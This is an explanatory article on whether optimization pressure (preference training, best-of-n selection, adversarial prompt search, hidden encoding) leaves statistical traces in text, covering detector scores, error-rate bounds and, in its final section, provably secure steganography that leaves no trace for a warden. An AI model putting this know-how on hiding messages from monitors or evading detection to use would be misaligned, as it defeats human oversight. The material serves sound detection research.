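# Statistical detectability of optimization pressure in text produced or shaped by AI systems

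## What optimization pressure is and how a trace of it is measured

Optimization pressure on text is any process that makes some texts more likely because they score well on an objective, such as a rater's approval, a correct answer, or a successful attack on a computer system. Developers of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, apply this pressure on purpose, and other people apply it to the models' inputs or outputs. Whether it leaves a measurable statistical trace is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. The answer matters to anyone who has little evidence besides the text, such as a company screening prompts for attacks, a laboratory checking whether its training has gone wrong, or a teacher assessing an essay.

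Most of the research concerns four kinds of pressure. In adversarial search, a program tries many variants of a prompt and keeps those that bring a model closer to an output its developer has forbidden. The resulting prompt may be gibberish, since readability is not part of the objective. In preference training, a developer trains a model further to produce answers that human raters like. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares two public versions of the model Llama-3-8B on open-ended requests. The "base" version, which has only learned to predict text, gave answers 3.15 times as diverse as those of the version with further training, counted in clusters of equivalent meaning. The further-trained version scored 5.95 times higher on a reward assigned by another model.

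Outcome-only training uses problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program rewards only the answer, so the reward shapes the reasoning only through the reasoning's effect on the answer. Hidden encoding means choosing among near-equivalent wordings so that the choices spell out a message. A simple scheme would use "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. The objective is for the recipient to recover the message without anyone else noticing it.

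### Machine-written, optimized, and optimized for what

Whether a machine wrote a text, whether the text was optimized, and what it was optimized for are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. An advertising slogan that an agency has tested on a thousand readers is heavily optimized, even though a person wrote it. A passage from a base model is machine-written, but nobody has optimized it for anyone's approval.

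Commercial detectors do not cleanly separate machine origin from the effects of further training. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models continue the opening sentences of human-written passages, then submitted the continuations to two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, the detectors returned average probabilities of human authorship of 96.7% and 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to answer requests, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. A machine wrote all of these continuations, so much of what the two detectors register must be the further training.

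Base-model text can be distinguished statistically from human text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector that learned from human text and the output of eight model variants, base and further-trained. It was right on 97.33% of new texts from the base model, compared with 100% for some of the further-trained variants. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) places the origin of the "AI voice" before any further training: across four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the two types did not differ significantly in their distance from human style on 24 features. The most likely explanation is that base models depart from human writing in ways that a detector finds only if it has learned from base-model text, and that further training adds departures of another sort. Either way, text that looks human to a detector may still have been written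 by a machine.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors therefore flagged fewer essays after both machine involvement and pressure towards an objective (richer wording) had increased. Careful users of such scores need to distinguish three claims that Schnell lists from weakest to strongest: that a text resembles machine text, that it came from a given source, and that a particular person did a particular thing. Each step requires fresh evidence.

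### A text as a string of probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the probabilities after "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald", with the rest spread over the other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A model is therefore a probability distribution over texts, and optimization pressure on the model is a change in that distribution.

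The method used to sample tokens also leaves a trace in the text. Most systems cut off the unlikely end of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to some share, often 0.9. Human writers have no such limit. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ranked the tokens of human fiction, news and encyclopedia text under five open models. The typical human token ranked first or second, but the mean rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally choose a very unlikely word. A cut-off at the top 10 tokens would have excluded about 18% of the human choices, and a cut-off at the top 50 about 8%. Machine text can therefore be more predictable than human text even without training for approval, so predictability alone is not a trace of training.

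Researchers measure how predictable a text is by the surprise of its tokens. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, their surprises are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, with a mean of 1.75. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the mean surprise, which here is about 3.4. This means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a series of draws from 3.4 equally likely tokens. The mean log-likelihood is the mean surprise with the sign reversed, or −1.75.

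Next-token entropy describes the moment before the token appears. It is the surprise to expect, averaged over all candidates in proportion to their probability. If a model gives four candidates probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

If one candidate has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to zero. Unlike perplexity, the entropy at a given position doesn't depend on which token the writer chose there, and much of detection involves comparing the two.

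### The instruments

The simplest measurements use the probabilities and ranks that a language model assigns to words. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) runs a text through a language model and measures three things at each word: its probability, its rank among the candidates, and the entropy of the model's prediction. It colours the word green if it ranked in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. Machine text of the time came out almost entirely green and yellow. Human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often, even where the model gave one word nearly all the probability. With the colours, 35 students' accuracy at distinguishing real articles from generated ones rose from 54% to 72%. Rank was more informative than raw probability. A simple classifier reached an AUROC (a measure of separation, defined below) of 0.87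 with the rank bands and 0.71 with average probability.

Raw predictability is an unreliable signal because some subjects are harder to predict than others, whoever writes about them. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. Asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 wrote a passage that is unsurprising to anyone who has seen the request. Without the request, which a detector does not see, the passage had a perplexity well above the average for human text, so a detector that relied on perplexity alone would have classified it as human. A detector therefore needs an estimate of how surprising the text should be. Two well-known zero-shot detectors, which use a language model's own probabilities and need no labelled examples, make this estimate in different ways.

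Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, takes a difference. At each position it holds the preceding text fixed and considers the alternative tokens that a model would have drawn there. From these it computes the log-likelihood to expect, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. The score of a text x is

(log p(x) − μ) / σ,

or how many standard deviations the text's log-likelihood lies above what the model would expect of its own choices. Take the four-token text again, and suppose the candidates at every position had the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The expected total surprise is 4 × 1.75 = 7 bits, the actual total is 7 bits, and the score is zero. If the text had used the most probable token each time, its surprise would have been 4 bits, which is 3 fewer than expected. One standard deviation is about 1.66 bits in this case, so the score would be 1.8. Sixteen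 such tokens in a row would score 3.6: the excess grows with the length of the text and the standard deviation only with its square root, which is why long texts are easier to classify than short ones.

Bao and colleagues found that machine text typically scores around 3 and human text near 0. Text sampled from the scoring model itself, with no cut-off, has an expected score of exactly 0, because the average surprise of a model's own samples is its entropy. A score of 3 therefore means that the text is more predictable than the model's unrestricted output. Sampling cut-offs raise the score in this way, and so does a source model whose probabilities are more concentrated than the scoring model's. On this measure, human text is much like an unrestricted sample. Garcés Arias and colleagues similarly found that the share of human tokens a cut-off excludes is close to the share of probability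 it discards, though they caution that this aggregate match does not prove the model right about human writing. Both results fit the observation that text from base models looks human to commercial detectors.

Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models and divides the mean surprise of the text under one of them by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. This logarithm is the mean surprise of one model's predictions under the other, calculated at each position in the same text. If the text's mean surprise were 1.75 bits and the denominator were 2.5 bits, the score would be 0.70. Text that scores below about 0.9 is classified as machine text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so it was classified correctly.

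A detector of machine text, such as Binoculars, does not measure optimization, and it may classify some kinds of optimized text as human. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, because the text appears so often in models' training data that they can predict it almost word for word. Human writing averages about 1, while strings of random tokens had a mean score of around 1.35, the most strongly human result in the study. If the output of an adversarial search resembles random tokens, it would presumably also score as strongly human, despite being extremely optimized.

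These two detectors also work less well on text from newer models. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) tested them on text that five recent models wrote in response to instructions, using a small model of 2 billion parameters for scoring. Mean AUROC was 0.588 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.599 for Binoculars, where guessing gives 0.5. In a closer study of one source model, the text was about as surprising as text written without instructions, but the cross-entropy used as a baseline was lower, either because the scoring models were more certain at each position or because they agreed more with each other. Measured against this lower baseline, machine text no longer looked unusually predictable. Plain mean entropy did better, at 0.812, and a new measure of how sharply entropy rises and falls along the text reached 0.871, though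 only 0.563 on biomedical answers. With access to the model that had written the text, the two-model methods performed best again, which shows that the trace was still present but hard to detect with a different model.

Trained detectors are classifiers fitted to texts labelled "human" and "machine". *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) explains that developers commonly build them by adapting an existing language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. Their performance depends mostly on the quality of the examples. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) start from about 28 million human documents dating from 2021 or earlier, when little machine text was in circulation. They train a first classifier, run it over these documents and pick out the ones it wrongly flags as machine text. For each of these they have a language model write a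 "mirror", a text on the same subject in the same form, and add both to the training set. Repeating this process forces the classifier to rely on differences that remain when topic and genre are the same. They report that this method catches more than 97% of the output of each of eight models while flagging 1% of human texts. However, no formula describes what such a classifier measures. It detects whatever separated the two sets of examples, which may be machine origin, preference training, or a habit of the particular models that wrote the mirrors.

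### From scores to error rates

All these instruments produce a score, and two summaries of how well a score separates two sets of text are common in the literature. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text (machine-written, say) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of positive texts a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of the negative texts. To avoid biasing the figure, Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set the threshold on half of their human documents and measured everything on the other half.

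AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those no one would use, so a useless detector can still score well. For example, a detector that ranks 10% of human texts above every machine text and the other 90% below has an AUROC of 0.90. But at a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of human texts, it catches no machine texts, because its highest-ranked texts are all human. Another detector might rank 80% of machine texts above every human text and scatter the rest at random among the human texts. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but it catches about 80% of machine texts at the same false positive rate. Shill and Nandi found a similar discrepancy on a public corpus of human and machine texts. RADAR, a trained detector, had an AUROC of 0.874 and Binoculars had 0.854, but at 1% false positives RADAR caught 24% of the machine texts and Binoculars caught 74%.

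The strict threshold matters because the texts a detector looks for are often rare. Schnell considers a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine essays, in a class where a machine wrote 1% of the essays. Among 10,000 essays, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so a flag is right about 16% of the time. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% reduces the wrong flags to 99, but a flag is still right only about 49% of the time. The same arithmetic applies when searching for attacks among ordinary prompts or for a hidden message among millions of innocent ones.

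### Three kinds of training, and what a trace is relative to

Supervised training, preference training and outcome-only training affect a model's wording in different ways. In supervised training, the developer already has the desired text and adjusts the model to raise the probability of each token in that text. Developers use this method to build base models from vast amounts of existing writing and to teach models from sample answers. In preference training, the model writes its own answers, a reward model scores each answer as a whole, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is trained on human raters' comparisons to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, so tone, length and layout affect the score if they affect raters' choices. A variant called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly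 to the comparisons. In outcome-only training, a program checks only the final answer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the purpose of this training as enforcing logical correctness. Wordings that lead to correct answers equally often earn equal reward, whether or not a human reader could follow them.

For preference training the change in the distribution has a known form. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, where the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new distribution and the old. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, set out the solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

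p_tuned(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with r the reward and Z a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The optimized model is the base model reweighted by reward. Take two answers that the base model would give equally often. If one has a reward higher by β, the tuned model gives it 2.7 times as often; if higher by 3β, 20 times as often. A weak penalty (small β) therefore means a large distortion. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the formula shows where to look for the trace, namely in the ratio of tuned to base probability.

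Liu and colleagues use the ratio as a detector. They compute log p_tuned(y) − log p_base(y) for a text, without its prompt, using a public pair of small models, and treat a high value as a sign that a machine wrote the text. On a benchmark of text from four assistants, the Llama-3.2-1B pair averaged 91.8 out of 100, against 87.7 for Binoculars with the same models. The Gemma-2-2B pair averaged 77.1, slightly below Binoculars. Preference training in one small model can therefore help detect the output of larger models from other companies, which suggests that raters' preferences push different models in similar directions. But the scores depend on which pair is used, which suggests that these directions are far from identical.

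The base model in that ratio is a reference distribution, and every detection method has one, even if its makers don't name it. Fast-DetectGPT compares a text with the expected choices of a scoring model, Binoculars with the disagreement between two models, and a trained detector with the human half of its examples. A developer is in the best position to measure optimization pressure if they have the model from before and after the optimization and can run both versions on the same prompts. The total variation distance between the two output distributions then limits how well any detector can tell them apart. An outsider who has only a finished text has neither distribution and must use a substitute for the reference.

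The usual substitute is human writing, which does not come from a single distribution. Schnell gives the examples of a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild taking an examination and a scientist writing in a second language. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) measured distances between texts and found that machine texts lie close together, while human texts scatter so widely that a classifier trained on some of them draws its boundary in the wrong place for others. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), for example, a public trained detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh. Resetting the threshold to allow 1% false positives did not help, because none of the public detectors in the study then caught more than 1.3% of the machine passages.

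Even within one language, the conditions of writing may affect how machine-like a text appears. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviewed 73 studies and found none that measured how the task, or the strictness of the required format, changes the machine-likeness of text when its origin is held constant. A threshold set on one body of human writing is therefore not guaranteed to work on another. An investigator can at least collect more comparable human examples for essays or news reports, but it is hard to say what human writing would be comparable to the reasoning text that outcome-only training produces.

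## Theory: how much optimization must change the statistics of text

The theory first assumes that an investigator knows the probability of every text before the optimization, p(y), and after it, q(y), so finding a reference distribution is not yet a problem. The best possible detector then makes errors only because the two distributions overlap.

### The best possible detector

A model with only four possible answers to a prompt might give them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 before optimization and 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 afterwards. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. Here that set is the last two answers, whose combined probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so TV is 0.3. A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.3. Schnell expresses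 the same limit as an error rate. If optimized and ordinary texts are equally common, the smallest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, or 35% here.

For a single text, log(q/p) is the weight of evidence that the text came from the optimized model. For independent texts, these weights add up. The KL divergence is the average weight over texts from the optimized model, which is 0.23 nats in the example. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

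Flagging a text y adds p(y) to the false positive rate and q(y) to the detection rate. To catch the most optimized text within a fixed limit on false positives, an investigator should therefore flag the texts with the highest ratio q(y)/p(y) first. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and the rule that flags every text above some ratio is the likelihood-ratio test. The four answers have ratios of 0.5, 0.67, 1.5 and 3. Flagging only the fourth catches 30% of optimized answers at a false positive rate of 10%. Flagging the third as well catches 60% at a false positive rate of 30%. No other rule catches more at those false positive rates.

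Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the limit into a bound on AUROC. At a false positive rate f, the detection rate is at most f + TV, and it cannot exceed 1. Averaging the smaller of these two values over all f from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A total variation of 0.2 allows an AUROC of at most 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a total variation of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of the target texts with a 1% false positive rate requires a total variation of at least 0.89.

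Even the likelihood-ratio test usually falls below this upper bound on AUROC. In the four-answer example, the bound is 0.755 and the test achieves 0.675. The total variation is the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate, but the test may reach that gap at only one threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds.

### One text or many

Sadasivan and colleagues applied their bound to single passages and drew a pessimistic conclusion. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has more than one text. Someone who suspects that a program runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. The total variation that matters is then the one between whole collections of n texts, and for independent texts it approaches 1 exponentially fast:

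TV for n texts = 1 − exp(−nC + o(n)).

Here o(n) is a correction that grows more slowly than n. C is the Chernoff information, which measures how fast errors of both kinds can shrink together. It equals the negative logarithm of the sum of q(y)^α p(y)^(1−α) over all texts, with α chosen between 0 and 1 to minimize the sum. If C is 0.01 nats per text, a single text allows an AUROC of at most about 0.63. With 500 texts, the best detector's two error rates add up to something on the order of exp(−5), or 0.7%.

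Chakraborty and colleagues also estimate how many texts a detector needs. If the total variation for one text is δ and the target AUROC is ε, the number is on the order of (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)). For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.99, this is 460 multiplied by an unknown constant. Halving δ quadruples the number of texts, which is slower growth than *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes when it calls the growth exponential in the overlap. Fewer texts are enough if the optimized source sometimes produces a text the reference never would, since one such text identifies the source.

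The earlier *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) measures sample size in tokens instead of texts and treats the tokens as independent. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of machine text that the best detector misses falls exponentially with the number of tokens. The rate of this decline is the KL divergence between human text and the model, which equals the logarithm of the model's perplexity on human text divided by the lowest perplexity any model could achieve. For a model with perplexity 10% above that minimum, the rate is 0.095 nats per token. Real tokens depend on one another, so this figure is best read as an optimistic guide.

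The experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues support the trend better than its size. As passages grew longer, the AUROC of public detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9. A simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. In theory, combining two independent scores with bell-shaped distributions would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else probably contributed, perhaps the use of the same passages in several pairs. They also estimated the best possible AUROC from word sequences, and the estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. This is weak evidence because most six-word sequences occur only once in a few hundred passages, so even two samples of human text would look very different.

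The exponential result assumes that the texts are independent and all come from the same source. Five hundred posts based on one template contain much less evidence than 500 independently written ones. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent texts, in which the required number of texts grows with the size of each group of related texts and the strength of the dependence within it. A teacher with one essay (n = 1) gains nothing from either theorem, although a long essay contains more evidence than a short one.

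Both sides of this exchange also assume that the human distribution is known. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) drops that assumption, because a university doesn't know how each student writes. Suppose that for 10% of students, the total variation distance between their writing and the machine's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine essays must flag at least 80% − 5% = 75% of those students' own essays, which is 7.5% of all human essays. If the university instead limits the false positive rate to 1% for every student, and the student who writes most like the machine is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays. Nobody has measured these distances in a real student body, so the numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

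More texts do not necessarily help in Garland's setting. If a student's writing is closer in KL divergence to the machine's than to the general human reference, each new essay adds, on average, to the evidence for the wrong conclusion. The remedy is a better reference, such as the profile of a student's earlier work that Garland recommends.

### What selection does to a distribution

The effect of optimization is easiest to calculate for best-of-n selection, in which a program draws n answers from the reference model, scores them on the objective and keeps the best. Developers use it instead of further training, and attackers use it to get past a model's safeguards.

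Best-of-n selection can return a text only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times the text's original probability. Selection therefore makes no text more than n times as likely. The same bound holds for any set of texts, including the set that a detector flags. If a detector flags 1% of ordinary answers, it flags at most 16% of best-of-16 answers, regardless of what information about the objective it uses.

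The KL divergence takes a little more work. Rank all possible answers by reward, and let u be the share of the reference distribution that scores below a given answer. If no single answer has much probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for ordinary answers. All n draws fall below the level u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has the density n × u^(n−1). This density is also the ratio q/p. Among the selected answers log u has a mean of −1/n, which gives

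KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers and the objective favours one of them, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula also overstates the change for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", because selection has little effect when the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

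The ratio n × u^(n−1) rises with the reward, so ranking answers by reward is the likelihood-ratio test. Its AUROC is the probability that a selected answer has a higher reward than a fresh answer from the reference model. If we draw n + 1 answers and set one aside as the fresh answer, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best of the other n beats the fresh one with probability n/(n + 1). For n = 16, this is 0.94. Beirami and colleagues call this probability a win rate and show that ties can only lower it.

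The following table shows how well a detector that knows the objective and the prompt can perform on one text, assuming that no single answer has a high probability. The total variation comes from a formula derived in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024).

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | Best AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
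|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 63% |

A test with an AUROC of 0.94 can thus detect only 15% of selected texts at a strict threshold. Detection improves quickly with more texts. If each text was selected from 16 candidates for a different prompt, the best test detects the selection 69% of the time with two texts and 97% with three, at a 1% false-positive rate. This test sums log u over the texts, so it requires knowing where each answer ranks among the reference model's answers to the same prompt.

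An observer who can measure only perplexity can detect much less. Suppose the objective is statistically independent of likelihood, so that predictable and surprising answers are equally likely to score well. Selection by reward then leaves the distribution of perplexities unchanged, and the AUROC is 0.5 for any n and any number of texts. Stronger pressure or more texts therefore make selection easier to detect only if the observer measures something related to the objective.

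Long texts limit a perplexity detector even when the objective favours predictable wording. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) that the log-perplexity of a long generated text converges to the model's average entropy, so nearly all of the 16 candidates will be close to that value. If an ordinary answer has a one-in-a-million chance of straying from it by some margin, the selected answer has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of doing so. The total divergence of 1.84 nats averages less than 0.004 nats per token over a 500-token answer.

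Beirami and colleagues also analyse searches that have no fixed n and continue until a text passes a test, as when an attacker tries prompts until one works. If a share w of the reference distribution passes, the KL divergence is log(1/w) and the AUROC of a detector that knows the test is 1 − w/2. The divergence is 3.0 nats if one try in 20 succeeds and 13.8 nats if one in a million does. In the second case, a text that passes is close to conclusive evidence of optimization. The trace is stronger when success is rarer without optimization, but only for someone who can run the test. The theorem does not establish whether the successful prompts look odd to anyone else.

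### What training with a KL penalty does

Training changes the model itself, so the pressure affects every answer it gives. The formula that Liu and colleagues use, in which the tuned distribution is the base distribution reweighted by reward, has a short derivation. Call the reweighted distribution q*, and let q be any distribution that training might produce. The formula gives the reward as r(y) = β × log(Z × q*(y)/p(y)), where Z is again the normalizing constant. Substituting this into the developers' objective cancels p and leaves

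average reward − β × KL(q from p) = β × log Z − β × KL(q from q*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is zero if q = q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the only optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof with β defined as the reciprocal of the β used here. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form through statistical physics and control theory and says that research on language models "largely rediscovered" it.

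Taking logarithms shows what a detector should measure:

log(q*(y)/p(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z.

For a given prompt, log Z is constant, so the likelihood ratio depends only on the reward and rises with it. The best test for tuning is therefore the reward, and detectors built on reward models use this fact. If the texts answer different prompts, the investigator has to subtract a baseline for each prompt, because Z depends on the prompt. An answer with a mediocre reward may be strong evidence of tuning if answers to that prompt are usually bad.

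Tuning is easier to detect when β is smaller. Suppose the rewards of ordinary answers to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Reweighting raises the mean by σ²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With β = σ, the mean reward rises by one standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats and the best possible AUROC is 0.76. With β = σ/2, the mean rises by two standard deviations, the divergence is 2 nats and the best possible AUROC is 0.92, but the detection rate at 1% false positives is only 37%.

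Any training method must change the distribution of text by some minimum amount to achieve a given gain in reward. Mroueh proves that the average reward can rise by at most √(2σ² × KL), provided that extreme rewards are no more common under the reference model than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Raising the average by two standard deviations therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 2 nats, and raising it by three requires at least 4.5. If extreme rewards are more common than that, a smaller change can produce the same gain. For objectives scored between 0 and 1, the gain cannot exceed the total variation distance, however the rewards are distributed. Raising a model's success rate from 20% to 70%, for example, requires a total variation distance of at least 0.5.

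Selection and penalized training require similar divergence from the original model for the same improvement, even though they don't produce the same distribution. In a three-answer example, Beirami and colleagues found that the two methods had nearly the same win rate at each level of KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared them on pools of 8,192 real responses per prompt. It measured how the achievable reward grows with the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, and found that the growth had the same form under both methods.

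*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also applies the formula to outcome-only training. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training multiplies the probability of every response that ends in a correct answer by the same factor. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) observes that penalized training preserves the base distribution apart from this reweighting. At the optimum, the best test is therefore whether the answer is correct, and the wording of the reasoning adds no further evidence. This test is weak, because if the base model was right 30% of the time, training can make a correct response at most 3.3 times as likely. Real training may depart from this optimum, and separate theorems address the language drift that can follow.

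Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that with no penalty, the highest average reward comes from a model that always produces the top-scoring text, or one of a few texts if several tie. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They cite milder forms of this collapse, such as less fluent and less varied output, in translation, summarization and dialogue. An observer can easily recognize a fully collapsed model without knowing the objective, because it repeats itself.

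### Whether detection must become impossible

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate human text more closely. If so, total variation shrinks and, by their bound, the best AUROC falls towards 0.5. To test the assumption, they trained small networks of different sizes on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate the total variation exactly. The larger networks came closer to the source. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text that it imitates, sorting the vocabulary into five groups and comparing sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell as the models grew. But merging tokens into groups can only hide differences, so a small distance between the grouped sequences doesn't imply a small distance between the texts.

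*Uncertainty in Authorship* (Ganie, 2025) states the argument in its strongest form. Training minimizes the KL divergence between human text and the model. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so as the divergence goes to zero, every detector's accuracy falls to chance. The paper also posits a trade-off between content and style by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but does not derive it. The KL argument is mathematically sound for a model that has only learned to predict human text, and it fits Xu and colleagues' finding that commercial detectors mostly classified base-model text as human.

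The argument fails for the models that people use, because they have also been trained for other goals. Suppose a base model matched the distribution of human writing perfectly. Preference training would reweight that distribution by exp(r/β), leaving it unchanged only if every answer to a prompt earned the same reward. Better imitation by the base model would not remove this difference. A perfect match would make the optimization easier to isolate, because human text would then be an exact reference distribution.

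A tuned model's measured win rate against human answers sets a minimum for how much the two sets of answers differ statistically. If a reward model prefers the tuned model's answers to human answers to the same prompts 80% of the time, it already works as a detector that distinguishes the two with an AUROC of 0.80. By the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, an AUROC that high requires a total variation of at least 0.37.

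None of this guarantees that optimized text stays detectable. Raters might prefer answers that sound more human, and then preference training would bring the distributions of human and model text closer together. A developer, or someone trying to evade detection, can also optimize text to resemble human writing, in which case stronger optimization would make it harder to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that any model could match the full variety of human writers. They are probably right about the population as a whole, but Garland's calculation shows that a model needs to resemble only some writers to make accusations against individuals unreliable.

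The lower bounds on how much optimization must change the statistics of text also apply only to objectives that some texts satisfy better than others. Sending a hidden message need not be such an objective, because the sender and recipient can agree on a key that determines which text stands for which message. With perfectly secure steganography, every text keeps exactly the probability it would have had without a hidden message.

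## Theory: when a hidden message leaves no statistical trace

Hiding a message differs from the pressures analysed so far because leaving no trace is part of the objective. The standard setting is the prisoners' problem. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed it in 1983, and *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, retells it. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they write to each other. If the warden detects a code, both go into solitary confinement. Encryption alone doesn't help them, because it conceals a message's content but not its existence. They need steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking text.

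In 1998 Christian Cachin restated the warden's task as deciding which of two distributions a text came from: covertext, which is ordinary text, or stegotext, which carries a hidden message. The warden knows the covertext distribution and how the scheme works, but not the secret key that Alice and Bob share. Cachin measured security by the KL divergence between the two distributions, and a scheme is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero.

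Zero divergence means that the two distributions are identical. A stegotext is then exactly as likely as a covertext to fall into any set of texts the warden flags, so every test has a detection rate equal to its false positive rate and an AUROC of 0.5. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, conclude that no statistical test can reliably detect the message in this case. More text doesn't help the warden, as long as Alice and Bob use fresh key material each time. The exponential gain from many texts that Chakraborty and colleagues proved requires the distributions to differ.

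### How distortion gives a message away

Suppose an ordinary writer chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and hiding a message shifts these to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

| Token | Probability in covertext | Probability in stegotext | Evidence for a hidden message (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.18 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.25 | +0.92 |

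Cachin's divergence is the average evidence against a hidden message when the text is ordinary:

0.6 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.18 − 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.072 nats per token (before rounding the logarithms).

Across 200 such tokens, this adds up to about 14.5 nats, or odds of roughly 2 million to one. If the text does contain a message, the average evidence for it is slightly larger, at 0.092 nats per token.

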